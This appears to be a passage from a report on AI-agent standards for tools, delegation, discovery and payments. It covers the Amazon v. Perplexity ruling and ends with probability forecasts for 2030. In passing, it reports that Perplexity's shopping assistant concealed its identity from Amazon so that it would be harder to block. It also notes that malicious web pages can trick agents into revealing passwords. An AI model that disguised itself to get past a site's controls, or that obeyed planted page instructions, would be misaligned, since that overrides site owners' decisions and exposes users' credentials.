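| AP2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | FIDO's members | Shops and payment companies decide which agents to trust |
| UCP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Council of ten companies | Each shop decides |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | Yes | Yes | Yes | OpenAI and Stripe at launch | OpenAI decides which shops can sell in ChatGPT |
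| x402 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Coinbase at launch | Anyone with the right currency can pay a site that accepts it |
| Card networks' schemes | In part | In part | In part | Each network | Approved agents, through member banks |

The main differences are in the last two columns. Members from Mastercard and Visa, the two largest card networks, chair the FIDO group that is developing AP2, according to the FIDO Alliance (2026). Their competitors may also need AP2, because it can work with any payment method. A second FIDO group is working on how agents prove whom they act for. Its chairs come from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, and its vice-chairs from Amazon, Google and Okta.

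AP2 also lets shops rely on a list of trusted companies that provide agents. Whoever compiles a widely used list could keep a new agent from paying, even though the agent's developer can read the specification and use the code for free.

### Many partners, few reported purchases

Most of the evidence of support for these protocols is lists of companies. FIDO's announcement includes statements from twelve companies and an estimate that agents' purchases could reach $5 trillion by 2030, but no count of purchases so far. UCP began in January 2026 with Google, Shopify, Etsy, Target and Wayfair, and Universal Commerce Protocol (2026) announced in April that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe had joined them. The list of companies steering UCP doesn't show how many people buy through it.

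*Developer's Guide to AI Agent Protocols* (Saboo and Overholt, 2026), a Google tutorial, has a restaurant's agent order salmon and olive oil for $294, but the manager's signature is simulated. It shows how the protocols fit together but can't show whether real shops and customers want them.

Agents can also shop without any of these protocols, by reading and clicking on ordinary web pages. TechRadar's *I tried to get ChatGPT Agent (and Gemini) to shop on Amazon* reports that ChatGPT's agent had no trouble with PetSmart's website and checkout but couldn't get into Amazon. Using ordinary web pages gives an agent far more shops to choose from than a new protocol does, but it also lets the agent easily use shops whose owners don't want it there.

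### Amazon against Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI start-up, released a browser called Comet in 2025. Its assistant can shop on Amazon through the customer's own account. Amazon had already told Perplexity that its agents were not allowed in the store. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes what happens when a customer asks Perplexity's Comet assistant to find a coat on Amazon. The assistant takes screenshots of the Amazon page in the customer's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site. A browser normally identifies itself to websites with a short text called a user-agent string. Perplexity chose not to use it to reveal when the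 assistant was active, which made the assistant harder for Amazon to block.

Amazon argued that the assistant acted autonomously, directed by Perplexity's servers, and that Perplexity was therefore entering Amazon's computers without permission. It pointed out that Perplexity itself had compared the assistant to an efficient human shopper. It also relied on a 2016 ruling against Power Ventures, a company that kept triggering messages on Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. Amazon added that the assistant might create security risks or fail to choose the best price.

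Perplexity replied that its servers never contacted Amazon's. It compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and payment details, and said any intention behind a purchase was the customer's. It also accused Amazon of trying to stifle competition and "bombard" users with advertisements, according to Atkins (2026), *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*.

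The district judge thought the case was close but ordered Perplexity to stop in March 2026. The appeals court put the order on hold, then lifted the order on 4 August. It held that the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. The hacking law is mainly criminal, and the judges worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary customers criminals. They also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Only one of the security risks its expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon.

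Amazon asked for a rehearing. A software industry association supported the request, arguing that the ruling left unclear when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit can continue in the lower court.

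Advertising helps explain why Amazon cares about outside shopping agents. It earned about $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*. An agent that goes straight to the best coat may never show its user the advertisements for other coats. Amazon also sells its own AI products, so outside agents compete with it.

The case resembles AOL's fight with Microsoft over MSN Messenger, except that Amazon sued, while AOL changed its software.

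### How a shop can still refuse

The ruling doesn't require Amazon to give Comet access. The judges limited it to the facts before them and said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Claims based on contract, tort or intellectual property also remain possible, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

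Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves in every request and leave when asked. They also forbid agents from imitating human typing or solving the puzzles that websites use to detect bots. On 14 August, ten days after the ruling, Amazon began requiring individual arbitration for most disputes with customers. A dispute with a customer over the use of an agent would therefore set no precedent for anyone else, as PPC Land's *Amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it* (2026) points out.

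Amazon sits on UCP's council but still refuses orders from outside agents. UCP specifies how an agent can order from a shop that accepts such orders, but doesn't require any shop to accept them. In February 2026, eBay also banned outside agents that place orders without human review, according to Swipe Insight's *Amazon and eBay block third-party AI tools as they build their own*.

Any program can copy another's user-agent string, the text a program sends to identify itself to a website, but it can't forge a cryptographic signature without the secret key. The internet company Cloudflare is promoting signatures as a way to identify agents. A shop could use them to admit an agent it trusts while blocking impostors, but it could also use them to more reliably block every agent except its own.

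### Personal agents as gatekeepers

A company that runs a popular agent could also become a gatekeeper. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Meta said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with its rival agent, Muse, according to the broadcaster CNA.

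Letting Dots use a person's email account doesn't let another company's agent send requests to Dots. OpenAI would have to accept those requests, for example over A2A, and it is unclear whether Dots or Muse accepts them from rivals' agents. If they don't, Ana's Dot and Ben's Muse could arrange a dinner for Ana and Ben only through something both agents can already use, such as email.

How much an AI agent's owner can charge a shop depends on how many of the agent's users would otherwise order from the shop directly. Suppose a shop earns $10 on each order and one agent brings it 30 orders a month. If all those customers would otherwise buy elsewhere, the agent's owner could charge the shop almost $10 an order. If half would order directly, the shop would still earn $150 after refusing the agent, so it would pay at most $5 an order.

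European regulators have begun to limit this kind of power by opening WhatsApp and Android to rival AI assistants. The Digital Markets Act also covers Amazon's marketplace, but it has no specific rule requiring Amazon to admit outside shopping agents. In the United States, the Ninth Circuit said explicitly that it was not establishing a legal regime for agents.

### The seven conditions

| Condition | Open protocols for checkout and payment | Agents' access to websites |
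|---|---|---|
| Benefit to lone adopters | Some for a shop if a popular agent already uses the protocol; little otherwise | Yes: an agent can use ordinary web pages without the shop's help, unless the shop blocks it |
| Free working code | Yes, for most of them | Not decisive: a shop can refuse an agent whatever code it runs |
| Largest firm's interest in connecting | Mixed: Visa and Mastercard help to lead AP2, but they also have their own schemes | Against: Amazon earns money from advertisements that agents can skip |
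| Control of identity and contacts | Payment companies hold card details, and lists of trusted agents could limit who can pay | Shops control customers' accounts; agents' owners may hold their preferences |
| Need for central handling of abuse | High: somebody has to settle fraud and mistaken purchases | High: shops have to tell customers' agents from harmful bots |
| Public money or mandate | Little | Little for shops; European orders cover WhatsApp and Android |
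| Pace of change | Fast: AP2's second version reorganised its mandates | Fast: shops and agents can each change their software at any time |

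## What the record predicts for each layer of agent standards

In 2030, most AI agents will probably still use an open specification to connect to tools. An open specification probably won't prevail in delegation, discovery or payments. In every layer, a network that anyone can join is less likely than the success of an open specification.

The figures below are this report's estimates for 31 December 2030. Halving an estimate's multiplier (explained below) gives the figure in brackets.

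| Layer | The specification stays open | Anyone can enter the network |
|---|---|---|
| Tool access | 0.80 (0.66) | 0.53 (0.40) |
| Delegation between agents | 0.40 (0.25) | 0.08 (0.04) |
| Discovery and identity | 0.26 (0.15) | 0.05 (0.03) |
| Payments | 0.37 (0.23) | 0.07 (0.04) |
| Access to websites | Already open | 0.25 (0.14) |

In the first column, most use runs on a specification that anyone may read and implement for free, even if one firm or body controls changes or access. In the second, a new company can also reach existing users without a dominant firm's consent. Android, for example, would fit the first column but not the second.

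### From past cases to odds

Each forecast starts with the closest past cases and the formula used earlier, $(s+1)/(n+2)$. It then adjusts the result for a condition that is present today, using odds:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{condition} \mid \text{open outcome})}{P(\text{condition} \mid \text{other outcome})}$$

A probability of 0.40 is odds of 2 to 3. If a condition is six times as likely to hold when the open side wins as when it doesn't, finding that it holds raises the odds to 12 to 3, or 4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.80. If the condition is only three times as likely, the odds rise to 2 to 1, a probability of 0.67.

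The multipliers come from the table of eleven contests. An open specification or open code won six of them, counting hybrids. In three of those six (TCP/IP, email and the Language Server Protocol), newcomers could also connect without anyone's permission.

| Condition | Outcome it bears on | Cases with the outcome | Cases without it | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest firm favours connecting | Specification stays open | 2 of 6 | 0 of 5 | 2.6 |
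| No effective public money or mandate | Specification stays open | 3 of 6 | 5 of 5 | 0.58 |
| Low need for central handling of abuse | Open entry, if the specification is open | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 4 |
| Moderate or high need for it | Open entry, if the specification is open | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.25 |
| Clear benefit to lone adopters | Open entry | 3 of 3 | 1 of 8 | 4 |

As before, the calculation adds one to each count and two to each total. For the first row, that gives 3/8 divided by 1/7, or 2.6. If a favourable condition is only partly met, the forecast uses half the multiplier.

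Each step uses only one multiplier because the conditions overlap. TCP/IP, email and the Language Server Protocol all benefited lone adopters and had little need to deal with abuse, so applying both multipliers would count the same three cases twice.

### Tool access

MCP most resembles TCP/IP, CORBA and the Language Server Protocol, which connected machines or programs rather than people. An open specification prevailed in two of those three contests, which gives a probability of 0.60, or odds of 3 to 2. The largest AI companies favour MCP because it brings them tools without giving away their users. Multiplying the odds by 2.6 to account for their support gives 3.9 to 1, or a probability of 0.80.

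The claim is that at least three of the five most-used AI assistants will connect to outside tools through MCP or another specification that anyone may implement free. Open entry also requires at least three to let ordinary users add any compatible tool without the assistant's maker approving it. Three of the six past cases with an open specification had open entry, so the starting odds are even. Abuse is a small problem for a company's own tools but a larger one for public servers, so the multiplier on those odds is 2 instead of 4. Open entry is therefore 67 per cent likely if the specification stays open, and 53 per cent likely overall.

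The blog post *MCP vs A2A in 2026* argues more confidently that the protocol that ships first and gains users nearly always wins, and that the contest was almost over once OpenAI adopted MCP. It compares that decision to Apple's 1998 release of the iMac with only USB ports, which forced printer and keyboard makers to adopt USB.

Early leaders have often lost, as AOL and Symbian did, but MCP is safer than either because its owner's rivals use it too. According to the post, a winning standard can also fragment. USB-C plugs fit any USB-C port, but one port may supply 5 watts and another 240. Similarly, assistants could all support MCP but implement different parts of it.

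Some forecasters expected MCP to lose support. In April 2026, traders on Manifold's play-money market *Major AI companies like OpenAI and Anthropic will stop investing in MCP* put the chance of that happening during the year at 59 per cent, but only about nine people had traded. The question came from Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026*.

That figure now looks much too high. In July, MCP's maintainers released an update that *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) called the protocol's biggest since launch. In August, MCP's two lead maintainers published their plans for the next versions in *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026).

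A protocol can also succeed too early. Morabito and Tatipamula (2026), in *The Internet of Physical AI Agents*, warn of "agentic ossification", in which corporate protocols become fixed before anyone understands their long-term effects. They are writing about robots, vehicles and medical devices, which may stay in use for decades while AI models and tool interfaces change within weeks. They cite QUIC, a transport protocol that Google developed, as an example of a better path. It went through years of standards work and a significant redesign before it became part of the internet.

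MCP is still changing. The July version removed sessions, the lasting connections that suited an application talking to a program on the same computer, and added a policy for retiring old features. Software developers can adapt to such changes in weeks, but the owner of a hospital robot may have to recertify it.

### Delegation between agents

An agent that delegates work needs other agents to accept it, so the closest cases are email, the two XMPP contests, RCS and federated social media. KQML and FIPA's language also count because they had the same purpose as A2A, although they failed without facing a proprietary rival. An open specification prevailed in two of these seven cases, which gives a probability of 0.33, or odds of 1 to 2. Cloud companies want agents to connect, but firms with popular assistants may not, so the forecast uses half of the 2.6 multiplier. This raises the odds to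 about 2 to 3, or a probability of 0.40.

The website veda.ng found no agent cards on 28 large consumer and business sites in 2026. The prediction is that by the end of 2030 at least 14 of those 28 will accept tasks from other companies' agents through a free public specification, which doesn't have to be A2A. Soria Parra and Delimarsky list messaging between agents among MCP's priorities, so MCP could replace part of A2A.

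Open entry would also require the 14 sites to accept tasks from a new company's agent without a gatekeeper's approval. Agents that take work from strangers need strong protection against abuse, so the chance of open entry, given an open specification, is 0.20. The overall chance of open entry is 0.08.

Sharma, de Vos and colleagues (2025) argue in *Collaborative Agentic AI Needs Interoperability Across Ecosystems* that agents need minimal shared standards to avoid splitting into closed groups. For example, an airline's booking agent may be able to choose seats, but agents that use a different protocol can't ask it to. They propose sharing only four things: message exchange, descriptions of how to interact, a way to keep track of a task, and discovery. They oppose imposing a single protocol and cite OSI as a warning.

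The paper was right that fragmentation was a problem, and companies have since reduced it. Two of the rival protocols it listed, A2A and IBM's, merged within months. But its comparison of agents to messaging apps weakens its case. WhatsApp and iMessage stayed separate because their owners chose not to connect them, even though a standard, XMPP, was available before either app existed. Minimal standards make cooperation easier for companies that already want it.

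### Discovery and identity

In six past cases, whoever kept the list of users or services strongly influenced who could be found. These were AIM, phone messaging, social media, Android, UPI and Pix, and the public UDDI registry. An open specification or open code prevailed in two of the six, which gives an estimated probability of 0.38, or odds of 3 to 5. No government requires agent directories to connect, so a multiplier of 0.58 applies to the odds and lowers the estimate to 0.26.

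The claim is that a free public specification will let an agent registered with one of the three largest American cloud companies (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) be found by agents on the other two clouds and prove its identity to them, without registering again. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) reports that the three companies' identity systems are currently proprietary and their discovery systems are separate.

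Dey and Viradecha are more hopeful. They expect that by 2030, either MCP, A2A and the chat protocol of Agentverse, a platform for hosting agents, will have converged, or a platform like Agentverse will be translating between them. The second possibility makes the prediction easy to fulfil, since Agentverse already connects to MCP. But of the about 204 functions listed in Agentverse's documentation, Dey and Viradecha found 29 fully working with a standard access key. A translator also wouldn't give anyone the right to search Amazon's directory.

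Even a shared directory would have to establish whether its entries are true. Xiong, Liu and colleagues see MCP, A2A and discovery protocols as complementary layers in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026), but they say that nobody has settled how to validate agent cards at scale. A fraudster can publish a correctly formatted card, so somebody will have to check the cards, and whoever does can exclude people. The chance of open entry is therefore about 0.05.

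Vint Cerf, who helped design TCP/IP, and Mallik Tatipamula of Ericsson want neutral bodies to do this work. *What Lessons Can We Learn from the Internet for AI/ML Evolution?*, on BLOG@CACM, sets out their proposal for an "IETF for AI" and for registries of agent identifiers, modelled on those for internet addresses and domain names. The domain name system is a good reason to be more optimistic, and adding it to the six cases as a success would raise the estimate from 0.26 to 0.32. But its managers inherited a single system from a publicly funded network, while the cloud companies already have three separate systems.

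### Payments

Only two contests involved payments. Cards beat HTTP's 402 code, while UPI and Pix beat cards and ended as hybrids. One success in two gives an estimate of 0.50, but with so few cases this mostly reflects the formula's starting assumption. UPI and Pix had strong government support, which the agent payment protocols lack. Multiplying the odds by 0.58 lowers the estimate to 0.37.

The claim is that Visa, Mastercard and at least five of the ten largest American online shops will accept authorisations from outside agents through the same free public specification. If that doesn't happen, it will most likely be because agents enter saved card details on ordinary web pages instead. SSL beat SET in much the same way, by working with what shops and customers already had.

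Open entry requires that a new company's agent can pay at those shops without approval from a card network, bank or other gatekeeper. Fraud makes this unlikely, with a probability of 0.07. Even if programs came to use x402 for tiny payments to each other, that wouldn't satisfy the claim.

### Access to users and websites

Websites already run on open specifications, so the only uncertainty is whether their owners will let agents in. The owners of AIM, the phone messaging apps, iMessage, the large social networks and Android could all refuse outsiders. Outsiders did not gain general access without the owner's consent in any of these five cases, although European law has forced some owners to grant access on limited terms. The starting estimate is therefore 1/7, or odds of 1 to 6.

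Unlike earlier outsiders, agents can use pages designed for people. This helps even the first agent, but only until the shop blocks it, so the forecast uses a factor of 2 instead of 4. The odds rise to 1 to 3. This gives a probability of 0.25 that at least five of the ten largest American online shops will let any agent that identifies itself place orders for a customer without a separate agreement with its developer.

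Marro and Torr (2025) expect much more in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*. They argue that language models remove two obstacles to connecting closed services. First, a model can read two systems' documentation, match their fields, and write the code to translate between them. Second, where a company offers no connection for software, an agent can click through its website as a person would. They conclude that closing a platform will bring its owner little benefit, because agents can replicate anything a person can do there.

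Their evidence for the second ability is strong. On WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, the best agents' success rate rose from about 9 per cent in 2023 to 72 per cent in January 2026, compared with 78 per cent for people. But WebArena's websites are copies built for testing, and nobody is trying to keep agents out of them.

Better models would have helped Microsoft get past AOL's blocks in 1999, but they would have helped AOL too. Amazon can also enforce its terms against customers and developers, however capable their agents are. Marro and Torr acknowledge that many terms of service forbid automated access and that platforms have begun to defend themselves.

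The argument is most convincing where a system's owner doesn't care whether an agent connects to it. A small charity with an old database may never have paid for a connection to its accounting software, and nobody would object if an agent built one.

Personal assistants are harder for another company's agent to use than websites, because the agent can't just open a page. The estimated probability that OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse will both accept requests from any company's agent by the end of 2030 therefore stays at 1/7.

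### Where the analogy is weak

The earlier contests may be poor guides to agent standards. TCP/IP spread over decades with public money, while private companies paid for MCP and spread it within months. Bucknall and colleagues note that such companies may see a protocol as a commercial asset. Also applying the 0.58 multiplier for missing public support to tool access would lower its estimate from 0.80 to 0.70.

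MCP's backers compete with one another but share its costs, which was rare in the contests over software and messaging. The closest precedent is Visa, whose member banks used its rules against American Express and Discover. Joint ownership protects the owners from one another but does little to protect outsiders.

Cheaper software for connecting assistants to tools could change more than either of these. Suppose 10 assistants each need to connect to 20 tools, and each piece of connecting software costs $5,000 to write. Separate connections cost $1 million, while a shared protocol needs only 30 pieces and costs $150,000. If a model can write each piece for $5, the saving from the protocol falls from $850,000 to $850. Companies would then have little reason to agree on a standard just to save programmers' time, and the claim about tool access could fail even if no one closed a protocol.

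Sharma and colleagues doubt that translation can replace standards, because translators go out of date when protocols change, the number of protocol pairs to maintain grows quickly, and each translator gives attackers another target. The first two objections have weakened, since a model can rewrite a translator whenever a protocol changes. The security objection still holds, and Marro and Torr themselves warn that a malicious web page can trick an agent into revealing passwords.

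Errors also accumulate when messages pass through several translators. If each one preserves the meaning of 99 per cent of messages, five in a row preserve about 95 per cent, which may be good enough for finding a restaurant but not for paying invoices. Translating a message also doesn't settle who is liable for a mistaken purchase, so standards for payment and identity will probably remain useful even if those for message formats matter less.

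The end of 2030 may be too early to judge these protocols, since Thaler and Aboba recommend waiting five to ten years. By then, MCP will be six years old, A2A under six, and Agentic Resource Discovery about four and a half. Software spreads faster than it did when they wrote in 2008, but contracts, laws and companies' habits still change slowly. If a forecast about A2A or payments proves false in 2030, it counts as a miss, but the protocol could still succeed by 2035.
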